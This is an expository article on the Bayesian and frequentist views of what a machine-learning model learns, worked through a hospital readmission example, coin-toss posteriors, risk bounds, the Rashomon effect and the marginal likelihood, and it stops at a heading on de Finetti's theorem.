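# Bayesian and frequentist framings of machine learning: what a model is taken to learn

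## Data, models and two meanings of probability

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by hand. Much of the field's theory comes from statistics, which has two main schools. Frequentists treat probability as the rate at which something happens over many repetitions, while Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief. The schools share most of their mathematics, but they suggest different accounts of what a program has once it has finished learning. In the frequentist account, it has a single rule that predicts well, while in the Bayesian account it has a weighting of all the rules that could explain the data.

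### A model that predicts readmission

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within thirty days of going home. It has records of 1,000 past patients. Each record pairs what the staff knew at discharge (age, diagnosis, number of admissions in the past year) with whether the patient returned within thirty days. These pairs are the training data. A model is a formula that predicts the second part of a record from the first, and its parameters are the numbers in it that can be adjusted.

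A very small model might use only the number of earlier admissions. It multiplies that number by 0.8, subtracts 1.55, and converts the result z to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A patient with three earlier admissions gets z = 0.85 and a forecast of 70%, and a patient with none gets a forecast of 18%. The parameters are 0.8 and −1.55. Any other pair of numbers would make another candidate rule, or hypothesis. A neural network is the same kind of object with far more parameters. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, write it as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of parameters, and they note that θ can contain more than 100 billion numbers.

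To choose among hypotheses, the hospital needs a score. A loss measures how bad a single prediction is, and the log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the model forecast a 70% chance that the patient would come back, the log loss is 0.36 if the patient did and 1.20 if the patient stayed home. For a patient who stayed home, raising the forecast to 99% increases the log loss to 4.6, because the log loss penalizes a wrong forecast more heavily the more confident it was.

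If the patients' outcomes are independent, the probability that a hypothesis gives to all 1,000 of them is the product of 1,000 probabilities. Taking minus the logarithm turns this product into the sum of the log losses, so the hypothesis with the lowest total log loss is the one that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. Statisticians call that probability, as a function of the hypothesis, the likelihood. The average loss on the training data is the empirical risk, and the expected loss on new patients from the same source is the risk. The hospital can compute the empirical risk but not the risk, which is what matters for next month's patients.

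Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual training method for networks, including large ones. It starts from random parameter values, picks a few records, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on those records, and repeats this many times with other records. Suppose the weight is currently 0.8, the constant is −1.55, and the batch holds one patient, who had three earlier admissions and was readmitted. The slope of the log loss for each parameter is the forecast minus the outcome, 0.70 − 1 = −0.30, times that parameter's input (3 for the weight, 1 for the constant). With a step size of 0.01, the weight rises to 0.809 and the constant to −1.547, which raises this patient's forecast from 70.1% to 70.7%.

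A flexible enough model can reach a very low training loss by memorising. Given every laboratory value on file, it may in effect store the fact that the patient with a potassium reading of 4.37 came back, which is true but doesn't help predict whether other patients will. Low loss on the training records together with high loss on new ones is called overfitting. The standard check is a test set, a batch of records that the hospital keeps out of training and uses only for scoring. An overfitted model can look reasonable from outside. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) mentions networks that learn to tell cats from dogs on too few photographs and sometimes rely on the background.

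Regularisation refers to methods that discourage such fits. A common one adds a penalty to the loss, such as a constant times the sum of the squared parameters, so that a parameter stays large only if this reduces the original loss by more than it increases the penalty. Another stops training when the loss on held-out records starts to rise.

### What a 70% chance is 70% of

The forecast for the patient with three earlier admissions is a 70% chance of readmission. The mathematical rules for probabilities are uncontroversial. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to checking AI methods in physics, notes that these axioms are consistent whatever one takes probability to mean. A doctor can't work out from the axioms alone how to interpret the 70%.

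On the frequency reading, a 70% probability means that of all the patients like this one, 70 in every 100 come back in the long run. The claim is about a group, and it is true or false whatever anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) quotes Richard von Mises, who first developed this view into a rigorous theory, dismissing one person's "probability of death" as meaningless, however much is known about that person's health. The entry adds that this understates his position, because his theory assigns probabilities only to infinite sequences, so even a group of a million patients would not have one.

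The rate also depends on which patients count as "like this one". Patients with three earlier admissions, patients over seventy with heart failure and patients who live alone will have different readmission rates, and this patient belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the group does not solve it. In the extreme case, the group contains one patient and the rate is 0 or 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) points out.

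A group's rate does not determine its members' individual risks, even when everyone agrees on the group. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015), which deals with forecasts of reoffending, defines a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, and notes that one person's outcome cannot fully determine that person's risk. The group risk is 70% both for a hundred patients who each have a 70% risk and for a hundred of whom seventy are certain to return and thirty are certain not to.

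On the belief reading, the 70% measures somebody's confidence that this patient will come back. The traditional way to make that precise is a bet. A doctor whose degree of belief is 70% regards 70 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the patient comes back. Suppose the same doctor would also pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the patient stays home. A bookmaker can then sell the doctor both tickets for $1.10, and because exactly one of them pays out, the doctor loses ten cents whatever happens. This is a Dutch book argument, the classic argument that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Two doctors with different background knowledge can follow those rules and still hold 70% and 50% without either having made a mistake, though "objective" Bayesians think the evidence should constrain the number much more tightly.

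Treating probability as having only two meanings is a simplification. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) reviews nine conceptions of probability and sorts understandings of it into "groupist" and "individualist" ones. Machine learning, though, relies mostly on two meanings, frequency and belief.

The two meanings differ most when the probability concerns the model rather than the patient. One example is the claim that there is a 90% chance that the true weight on earlier admissions lies between 0.6 and 1.0. For a frequentist, the weight is a fixed, unknown number that does not vary from one occasion to another, so it makes no sense to give it a probability, as *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) explains. For a Bayesian, the claim is an ordinary one, because the probability describes what someone knows about the weight. The weight itself can still be fixed, and the textbook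 *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) stresses that the Bayesian view does not deny that true values exist.

A belief about the true weight is hard to interpret as a bet, because nobody will ever observe that weight and so the bet can never be settled. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the belief reading, answered that beliefs about parameters get their content from the predictions they imply, and one can bet on those.

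### Three choices under two labels

In machine learning, the labels "frequentist" and "Bayesian" usually stand for a bundle of choices. One is what probability means. Another is the training procedure, which can search for one good parameter setting or average the predictions of many settings, giving more weight to those that account better for the data. A third is whether to judge a learner by how it would perform over many repeated datasets or by whether its conclusions follow coherently from its assumptions and the one dataset in hand. These choices are grouped by custom rather than logical necessity, and people often mix them.

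Roberts and Yaida rank the procedures, half in jest, by their Bayesian purity. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter setting with the lowest total log loss, is the "impure" Bayesian approach. The MAP estimate is "less impure". It combines the likelihood with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings before the data are in, and picks the single setting where the resulting density is highest. Pure Bayesians, Roberts and Yaida write, "always integrate", meaning that they average over every setting. The MAP estimate does not fit neatly into either the Bayesian or the frequentist camp. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, it is exactly the calculation in the hospital example that penalises squared parameters. An engineer who adds the penalty because it lowers the test loss and a Bayesian who thinks large weights improbable get the same parameters.

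The meaning of a probability can also change while everything else stays the same. To start training, a programmer draws each weight at random from a bell curve. That curve describes frequencies, since the starting weights will follow it over ten thousand runs of the program. Roberts and Yaida reinterpret the same curve as a prior, a statement of belief about the weights. They say they use whichever interpretation suits the problem.

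The standard of success matters most to anyone who has to rely on the result. The encyclopedia entry on statistics has an example, adapted from Ronald Fisher, of a student who claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She gets five cups out of five. Someone who was guessing would do that one time in 32, so a test that credits the talent to anyone who gets all five right will wrongly credit about 3% of guessers. This is a guarantee about the test over many uses, but it doesn't give the probability that this student has the talent, which requires a prior. If we start with a one-in-three belief that she has it, and having it means being right three times in four, the five cups raise that belief to about four in five. This figure is about her, but it is only as reliable as the prior. *Philosophical foundations of statistics* (2026) reports a similar division in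 the science of measurement, where frequentist statistics is used to estimate the uncertainty of the measuring procedure and Bayesian statistics to estimate the uncertainty of the quantity being measured.

A Bayesian procedure can be evaluated by frequentist standards. The hospital could average over many parameter settings, flag every patient whose averaged forecast exceeds 50%, and count the wrong flags over the next 5,000 discharges. According to *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025), a growing number of statisticians in both schools think it is fundamentally important to evaluate procedures over repeated samples, even though they disagree about what probability represents. Conversely, several offshoots of classical statistics treat the likelihood as a measure of evidential support, a notion from the belief interpretation of probability, but still do not assign probabilities to hypotheses.

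*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) notes that a posterior, the distribution over hypotheses after seeing the data, can be read as a frequency. In one such reading, the true parameter varies across a long run of imagined studies according to the prior. The posterior is then the distribution of true parameters among the studies that produced the observed data.

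### A function, or a state of belief about functions

Separating these choices leaves open whether training produces a function or a state of belief about functions.

Under the first answer, training in the hospital example ends with a file containing −1.55 and 0.8, and the patient with three earlier admissions gets a forecast of 70%. Suppose two other settings fit the records nearly as well. With −1.3 and 0.6 the same patient gets 62%, and with −1.75 and 1.0 the forecast is 78%. Suppose a second learner keeps all three settings and, in light of the data, gives the original a weight of one half and the others a quarter each. Its averaged forecast is also 70%. A doctor who sees only that number cannot tell the two learners apart, although only the second has kept the information that plausible forecasts range from 62% to 78%.

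The averaged forecast is itself a function from patients to numbers, so a Bayesian learner has a function as well. The dispute is over whether the spread of parameter settings behind that forecast is part of what the learner got from the data, and whether it is useful enough to justify what it requires. It requires a prior and an average over all parameter settings, which becomes intractable when there are many parameters, as Arbel and colleagues note. The question is harder for an ordinary network because SGD produces only one setting. It is then not obvious whether talk of belief describes anything in the network or only the reasoning of the people who study it.

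### From Bayes to Bayesian neural networks

Both meanings of probability have long histories. In an essay published in 1763, after his death, the English minister Thomas Bayes reasoned from observed outcomes back to the unknown chance that had produced them. Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the idea into a general method and defined probability as the share of favourable cases among all "equally possible" cases.

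According to the encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of*, Fisher thought the method of Bayes and Laplace applied only where observed frequencies supplied the prior, and in the 1920s he replaced it with maximum likelihood and significance tests. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson based testing on error rates over repeated use, and Neyman insisted that a test was a rule for acting, not an inference about the hypothesis.

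From the 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked together in Moscow on when a low empirical risk guarantees a low risk, without assuming that any of the hypotheses is true. In 1984 Leslie Valiant added the requirement that a learner should, with high probability, find a good rule in a feasible amount of computing time.

Researchers began applying Bayesian methods to neural networks around 1990. David MacKay compared networks by their marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior, and argued that this comparison automatically favours simpler models. In his 1995 thesis, Radford Neal sampled many weight settings from a network's posterior and averaged their predictions.

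## Learning as choosing one function

The theory that Vapnik and Chervonenkis began in Moscow treats a trained model as one function, picked from a set of candidates because it does well on the training data. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) describes three components: a generator that produces inputs, a supervisor that supplies an output for each, and a learning machine that can compute any function in a given set. At the hospital, the generator is whatever sends home patients of particular ages with particular diagnoses, the supervisor is whatever determines who comes back, and the learning machine is the readmission formula with its adjustable parameters. The generator and the supervisor each follow a fixed, unknown probability distribution. Vapnik defines learning as finding the function in the set that best approximates the supervisor's responses.

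### Empirical risk minimisation

The best function is the one with the lowest risk, which the hospital can't compute. Vapnik's answer is to minimise the empirical risk instead.

The hospital first fixes a class of functions, such as every setting of the two-parameter readmission formula. It then picks a loss and collects records, which it assumes are independent draws from a single source. Finally it chooses the function with the lowest average loss on those records, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. With squared loss this is least squares, and with log loss it is maximum likelihood. No step involves a prior, and the class need not contain a true account of why patients come back.

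Most of the theory is about how far the chosen function's risk can exceed its training loss.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Suppose the hospital wants a yes-or-no flag for each patient, and the loss is 1 for a wrong flag and 0 for a right one. The risk is then the share of new patients whom the rule flags wrongly. Patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so even someone who knew the source perfectly would flag some patients wrongly, say 20%. The best rule in the hospital's class has a risk of 23%. The rule with the lowest training error has a risk of 24.5%. SGD stops slightly before reaching that rule and returns one with a risk of 25%.

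The hospital's rule is 5 points worse than the best possible. Three of those points are approximation error, which comes from choosing within a limited class of rules. Another 1.5 are estimation error, which comes from judging rules on a finite sample. The last 0.5 is optimisation error, a term that *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added to the older two-part split. Optimisation error can be negative, and stopping training early can help, because a rule that fits the training data slightly worse may do better on new patients.

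A larger class usually lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error. In the course notes *Statistical Learning Theory*, Sutherland (2025) fits polynomials of rising degree to noisy samples from a cubic curve. The best straight line has a squared error of 1.71 on the training points and 1.22 on test points. For a cubic, the errors are 0.23 and 0.34. At degree nine, the training error falls to 0.07 but the test error rises to 3.08. At degree fourteen, the training error rounds to zero and the test error is 778,473. The straight line does poorly because of approximation error. The degree-fourteen class contains the true cubic, so its approximation error is zero and its failure is due entirely to estimation error.

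Optimisation matters most when computing time runs out before data does. Bottou and Bousquet point out that the training loss is only a stand-in for the risk, so minimising it very precisely has little value. A less precise method that processes more records in the same time may do better. In their analysis, stochastic gradient methods were the worst at minimising the training loss but gave the lowest risk for a given amount of computing. The analysis covers models that are linear in their parameters and have a convex loss (one where any local minimum is also a global minimum), so it does not cover deep networks.

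### A guarantee for a thousand rules

The hospital can bound the gap between training error and risk without knowing anything about the source. If someone wrote down a single rule before seeing the data, its training error is an average of n independent results, each 0 or 1, and its risk is the expected value of that average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the risk exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 records, a gap of more than about 0.012 has a probability of at most 5%.

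This doesn't apply directly to the rule that training selects. *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) explains that the choice of rule depends on all the records, so the rule's losses on those records are no longer independent. For example, if 1,000 rules each flag patients by tossing a coin, every rule has a risk of 50%, but on 100 records the luckiest will typically be wrong only about 34% of the time. On 10,000 records, the luckiest will typically be wrong about 48.4% of the time.

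The way round this is to require that no rule in the class look much better than it is. The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Write |H| for the number of rules. The probability that at least one of them has a risk more than ε above its training error is then at most |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

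risk ≤ empirical risk + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The selected rule is in the class, so the bound holds for it too, however the hospital selected it.

For 1,000 rules, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 6.91 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.000495, and the square root of that gives a margin of about 0.022. A rule that is wrong on 24% of the training records therefore has an error bound of 26.2% on new patients. With only 1,000 records, the margin would be 0.070. With 10,000 records, going from a thousand rules to a million raises the margin only from 0.022 to 0.029, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of rules.

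The 95% refers to datasets. If 100 hospitals each drew 10,000 records from the same source and considered the same 1,000 rules, on average at least 95 of them would get a dataset on which all 1,000 rules satisfy the bound. On each of the other datasets, at least one rule would look better than it is by more than the margin, and because training favours rules that look good, it may well select that one. A hospital can't tell which kind of dataset it has. The 95% is therefore neither the share of rules that satisfy the bound nor the probability that this hospital's rule has a risk below 26.2%. That probability would require a prior, as it did for the tea taster.

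The bound holds even if all 1,000 rules are wrong about how readmission works, which is why Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls it agnostic. If one of the rules were perfect, the hospital would keep a rule with no training errors. The bound on that rule's risk, with the same 95% confidence, would tighten to (6.91 + 3.00)/10,000, or about 0.1%.

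For neural networks, the number of rules becomes unmanageably large. Sutherland observes that every model on a computer belongs to a finite class because it occupies a finite number of bits. A 100-megabyte network has 800 million bits and so at most 2^800,000,000 settings. A bound of this type needs about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with a probability of just 50%, an error rate within 20 percentage points of the best in that class. The requirement is so high partly because the union bound treats two networks as unrelated even if they differ by 0.00001 in one parameter. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways a class can label a given set of points, which gives usable bounds for some infinite classes. Another refinement divides δ unequally among the hypotheses, which leads to bounds weighted by a prior.

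Vapnik also used the margin to choose between classes of rules. Suppose the thousand rules belong to a larger class of a million, and the best training errors in the two classes are 24.0% and 23.8%. If the hospital splits its 5% failure probability evenly between the classes, the margins are about 2.3 and 3.0 points. The guarantees are then 26.3% and 26.8%, so the hospital should choose the rule from the smaller class. Vapnik calls this structural risk minimisation, and a penalty on squared parameters is one way to do it. He reports that a five-layer network trained by plain empirical risk minimisation misread 5.1% of test digits from a US postal database, and that a special form of the penalty reduced this to 4.1%, compared with roughly 2.5% for people.

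### The loss sets the target

These guarantees compare a function's losses on old and new data. They don't determine what a function with the lowest possible risk would compute, which depends on the loss function.

Lecture notes from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris show that an unrestricted function minimises the risk by minimising the expected loss separately at each input, because the risk is an average over inputs. We can therefore consider one kind of patient at a time. Suppose 70% of the patients with three earlier admissions come back, and the model forecasts the same probability q for all of them. The expected squared loss is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². Its slope is 2(q − 0.7), which is zero only at q = 0.7. The expected log loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), and its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is also zero only at 0.7. The average log loss is 0.61 for a forecast of 70%, 0.69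 for 50% and 0.76 for 90%.

Under squared loss, the target is the conditional mean, the average outcome among cases with the same input. Under log loss, it is the conditional probability. The two are the same when the outcome is coded as 0 or 1 (University of Washington lecture notes). If the hospital only counts wrong flags, the target is the more likely outcome, so a patient with a 51% chance of returning gets the same flag as one with a 99% chance.

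The choice of loss matters more for quantities like length of stay. Suppose that of ten patients with the same record, nine stay two days and one stays thirty-two. The mean, five days, minimises squared loss, though none of the ten stayed five days. The median, two days, minimises absolute loss. Someone planning how many beds to staff needs the mean, while a patient deciding what to pack would be better off with the median.

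A network trained with log loss thus learns to output probabilities. A language model, for instance, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The network is still not Bayesian, because training has selected one parameter setting, which defines one function whose values are probabilities. A 70% forecast from it doesn't include the spread from 62% to 78% that the learner with three weighted settings kept.

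Textbooks confusingly call the function that matches the target at every input the Bayes predictor, and its risk the Bayes error. Both depend only on the source and the loss, and neither involves a prior over hypotheses.

### Universal approximation

The class may not contain a function that matches the target everywhere. For neural networks, the universal approximation theorem shows that a close approximation exists when the target is continuous. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function, and the output is a weighted sum of the units. If the nonlinear function is continuous and isn't a polynomial, then for any continuous target on a closed, bounded region and any positive tolerance, some network of this kind stays within that tolerance of the target over the whole region.

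In *Universal Approximation*, Sutherland (2025) proves a one-dimensional version by building the network. Suppose the risk of readmission depends only on age, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the slope of the risk curve never exceeds 2. A network can match the curve within 0.01 using 200 thresholds spaced 0.005 apart. Each hidden unit switches from 0 to 1 when the age passes its threshold. The output layer multiplies each unit's output by the change in risk since the previous threshold, then adds the results to the risk at age 0. The total equals the true risk at the last threshold passed, and the true risk can't change by more than 0.01 before the next one.

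The result is a lookup table in the form of a network. With ten inputs instead of one, a grid that fine has 200^10 cells, or about 10^23. Some such rapid growth is unavoidable for arbitrary continuous functions, but functions with more structure can be approximated with smaller networks. Zhao describes a theorem that Andrew Barron proved in 1993, which says that for functions without too much rapid oscillation, the squared error of a suitable network with k hidden units shrinks in proportion to 1/k, without the need for a grid.

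We can't infer from this which function training will find. The construction sets each weight using values of the true function, which a learner doesn't have. Sutherland remarks that decision trees can approximate everything too, though people seldom say so. A class that can approximate every continuous function can also fit any yes-or-no labels on any finite set of distinct points, even random labels, so a good fit to the training records is not in itself evidence that the learned function is close to the true one. (The no-free-lunch theorems are related results about learners in general.) Finding the best fit is also hard, since minimising the squared training loss is NP-hard in the worst case even for a single unit of the common type that outputs its weighted sum when positive and zero otherwise.

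Two papers from 2021 prove limits on learning a function even when a network can approximate it well. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021) considers a learner that knows only that networks approximate the true function well and that can ask for its values at chosen points. To guarantee an error below ε everywhere, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least like (1/ε)^d, where d is the number of inputs, however small the approximating networks are. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) shows that gradient descent can learn a function with a deep network only if a shallow network can approximate that function at least weakly. If no shallow network can, gradient descent cannot learn the function, even if some deep network computes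 it.

### What one chosen function leaves out

Under this framing, the hospital has to specify where its data come from. The guarantee applies to new patients from the same source as the 10,000 records, so anyone relying on it has to ask whether next winter's patients qualify. *NN Generalization*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Isola, 2024), gives an extreme case in which a classifier of cats and dogs is trained only on cats. The framing also makes the loss explicit, which raises the question of whether missing a readmission is really as bad as a false alarm.

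This framing also tolerates wrong models. The Windows on Theory blog essay *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* compares Ptolemy's model, in which the planets circle the Earth on adjustable epicycles, with Copernicus's first model. Copernicus correctly put the Sun at the centre, but Ptolemy's predictions were more accurate, so Ptolemy's model is better by the standard of risk. The essay places machine learning firmly in the tradition that the statistician Leo Breiman called algorithmic modelling, which looks for accurate predictions without assuming anything about how the data arose. It also argues that approximating a function is a poor description of what deep learning does. This dispute matters most for behaviour outside the training data.

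Choosing one function hides the others that would have done as well. Empirical risk minimisation returns a single function, and in case of a tie Sutherland lets it return any of the tied functions. The finite-class bound gives the same margin to every rule in the class, so it can't help choose between two rules with equal training error. Yet two rules that are each wrong on 10% of patients can disagree on as many as 20% of them, if they are wrong about different patients.

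Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, and later researchers defined the Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose training loss is within some tolerance of the best. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the size of that set from two kinds of difference among its models. The models may give different predictions for individual cases, or they may make the same prediction from different input features. The second kind is a problem for anyone who wants to explain a model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set", and another training run could have produced an equally good model that works differently inside.

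A test set drawn from the same source can't show which of these models to trust. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites work by D'Amour and colleagues, who found that a single training pipeline can yield predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but differently under stress tests. They concluded that a model's credibility should be judged by stress tests, not held-out accuracy. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), on financial time series, likewise treats a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient.

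Sutherland gives a small example of how models that fit the data equally well can make different predictions on new records. Suppose a dataset records each person's height in both metres and inches, and a model must predict the height in metres. One model uses only the metres column, with a weight of 1, and another uses only the inches column, with a weight of 0.0254. They give identical predictions on correct records, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. But suppose a clerk enters 180, the height in centimetres, in the inches column for someone 1.80 metres tall. The first model still predicts 1.80 metres, while the second predicts 4.57 metres.

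Because risk is an average over the source, it puts no weight on inputs that the source never produces and very little on rare ones. Zhao notes that a function can approximate well on average and still behave badly in regions of negligible probability. Suppose the hospital treats only adults, and two rules agree about every adult but give opposite flags to every child. The two rules have the same risk, and the hospital can't tell from its records which one it has.

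## Learning as a posterior over hypotheses

A Bayesian learner would keep both of the hospital's rules. Both fit the adult records equally well, so if they seemed equally plausible beforehand, they still do. The learner therefore weights the two hypotheses equally and averages their predictions, which gives a 50% chance that a given child needs a flag. A coin example shows the same method with less arithmetic.

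### Three heads in three tosses

Suppose someone tosses an unfamiliar coin three times and gets three heads. Each hypothesis is a number θ between 0 and 1, the probability of heads on any toss. The tosses are independent once θ is fixed, so the likelihood of θ is θ³. This is 0.125 for a fair coin, 0.729 for θ = 0.9, and 1 for a coin that always lands heads. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore θ = 1, which implies that the next toss will be heads with probability 1.

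The Bayesian calculation needs a prior. A uniform prior gives every interval of θ a probability equal to its length. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1:

posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) / ∫ prior(t) × likelihood(t) dt.

With the uniform prior, the product is θ³, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/4. The posterior density is therefore 4θ³, the Beta(4,1) distribution. It is highest at θ = 1, the maximum likelihood estimate, but much of the probability lies at lower values. The chance that the coin favours tails has fallen from 50% to (1/2)⁴, or about 6%.

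To forecast the next toss, the learner averages θ over the posterior. The integral of θ × 4θ³ from 0 to 1 is 4/5, so the posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.8.

If the next toss is heads, the Bayesian forecast has a log loss of 0.22 and the maximum likelihood forecast has a log loss of 0. If it is tails, the Bayesian forecast has a loss of 1.61. The maximum likelihood forecast gave tails a probability of zero, so its loss is minus the logarithm of zero, which is infinite. Its average loss then stays infinite, however good the later forecasts are.

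The gap closes with more data. Under a uniform prior, the forecast probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. After 300 heads in 300 tosses, it is 99.7%. Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, says that the difference between the two approaches depends on how sharply the posterior peaks. He argues that it should be large for neural networks, because many settings of the weights usually fit the data well.

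The change from 1 to 0.8 comes entirely from the averaging. A flat prior doesn't move the posterior's peak, so a learner who used it and then picked the most probable θ would still forecast heads with certainty. Wilson considers averaging, which statisticians call marginalisation, the distinguishing feature of a Bayesian method, more so than the prior or even Bayes' rule.

### Why the average is the best forecast

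Suppose the prior is literally true, so that a machine makes coins whose heads probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone picks a coin, tosses it three times and asks for a forecast of the fourth toss. Over many repetitions, when the first three tosses are heads, the fourth is heads 80% of the time. The best forecast in those cases is therefore 80%, for the same reason that 70% was the best forecast for a group of patients of whom 70% come back.

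The general proof is short. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the posterior predictive probabilities of the possible outcomes, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be any other forecast. If the prior describes how hypotheses arise, outcome i follows this dataset with probability pᵢ. The expected log loss of q then exceeds that of p by

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1. Setting x = qᵢ/pᵢ shows that each term of the sum is at least pᵢ − qᵢ. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so these differences sum to zero and the excess can't be negative. Therefore no forecast beats the posterior predictive after this dataset. The same is true for every other dataset, so no forecasting method beats it on average.

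The excess is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q. George, Liang and Xu (2006), in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback-Leibler loss*, credit the result to the statistician John Aitchison. They add that in their problem, the posterior predictive is not the forecast of any single hypothesis unless the prior puts all its weight on one point.

The same thing happens with the coin when we forecast two tosses instead of one. The posterior predictive gives two heads a probability of 2/3 and two tails a probability of 1/15, while a coin with θ = 0.8 would give 0.64 and 0.04. A coin that matched the 2/3 would give two tails a probability of only 0.034. The posterior predictive makes matching tosses more likely than a single coin with the same overall rate of heads does, because a first tail is evidence that the coin is less biased toward heads than it seemed.

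All this depends on the prior matching how the machine makes coins. If the machine makes only fair coins, a forecast of 80% has an expected log loss of 0.92, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%.

Averaging can still forecast better than plugging in a single estimate, even without a true prior. Suppose an instrument has bell-shaped errors with variance 1, and someone takes one reading and must forecast the next. Treating the first reading as the true value gives a bell curve of variance 1 centered on that reading. Starting from a flat prior and averaging over the possible true values gives a bell curve with the same center but variance 2, because the first reading was also off by an unknown amount. The expected excess log loss is 0.50 for the plug-in forecast and 0.35 for the average, whatever the true value is. George and colleagues also credit this result to Aitchison.

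The Bayesian forecast's advantage shrinks quickly as readings accumulate. With the mean of 100 readings, the excess loss is 0.00500 for the plug-in forecast and 0.00498 for the Bayesian one. According to *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007), large samples usually follow this pattern. With p parameters and n observations, the leading term of the excess is p/(2n) for both forecasts, and they differ only in smaller terms. That calculation keeps p fixed while n grows, so it doesn't show that the two forecasts would be similarly close for a network with more weights than training records.

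### The probability of the data under a model

The 1/4 that rescaled the posterior is the marginal likelihood. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, describe it as the probability of generating the dataset by first drawing the parameters at random from the prior. It can be used to compare whole models, each with its own prior.

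Two models can describe ten tosses of a coin. In the first, the coin is fair. In the second, its bias is unknown and has a uniform prior. The second model gives every number of heads from 0 to 10 the same probability, 1/11 or 9.1%. The fair-coin model gives five heads a probability of 24.6% and nine heads a probability of 1.0%. Five heads therefore favour the fair coin by a factor of 2.7, and nine heads favour the unknown bias by a factor of 9.3.

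The second model includes θ = 0.5 as one of its settings, so its best fit is always at least as good as the fair-coin model's. The fair-coin model can still have the higher marginal likelihood, because each model's probabilities for all possible datasets must add up to 1, and a model that spreads its probability over many datasets has less for each one.

Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with data that lie on a straight line. One model is a line with an unknown slope and the other is a polynomial with 100 terms, with the same bell-shaped prior on every coefficient. Both can fit the data perfectly, but random coefficients for the polynomial almost never produce a straight line. Lotfi and colleagues also cite an analysis of Mercury's orbit. General relativity allowed very few orbits, and the observed one was among them, so it had a much higher marginal likelihood than rival explanations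 such as an undiscovered planet.

The penalty is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. This ratio is called the Occam factor, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. The marginal likelihood is roughly the likelihood of the best setting times this factor. For three heads, the best likelihood is 1. The posterior has a height of 4, so its effective width is 1/4, and the prior has a width of 1. The product is 1/4, which is exact in this case.

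The marginal likelihood is also the product of the probabilities the learner assigns to each observation given the ones before it. With the uniform prior, the learner gives the first head a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3 and the third 3/4, and the product is again 1/4. The negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood is therefore the learner's total log loss when it predicts the observations one at a time.

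A high marginal likelihood doesn't guarantee good predictions later. Suppose one model has a log loss of 0.5 on each of 100 records. Another has a loss of 3 on each of the first ten, while it is still learning, and 0.3 on each of the other ninety. The totals are 50 and 57, so the marginal likelihood is higher for the first model by a factor of about 1,100, even though the second now predicts better. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the marginal likelihood is well suited to testing fixed hypotheses but only loosely related to how well a trained model will generalise, and they found cases where better network architectures had lower marginal likelihoods. They partly remedy this by leaving the losses on the first part of the data out of the total. Leaving out the first ten records in this example changes the totals to 45 and 27.

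### De Finetti's theorem

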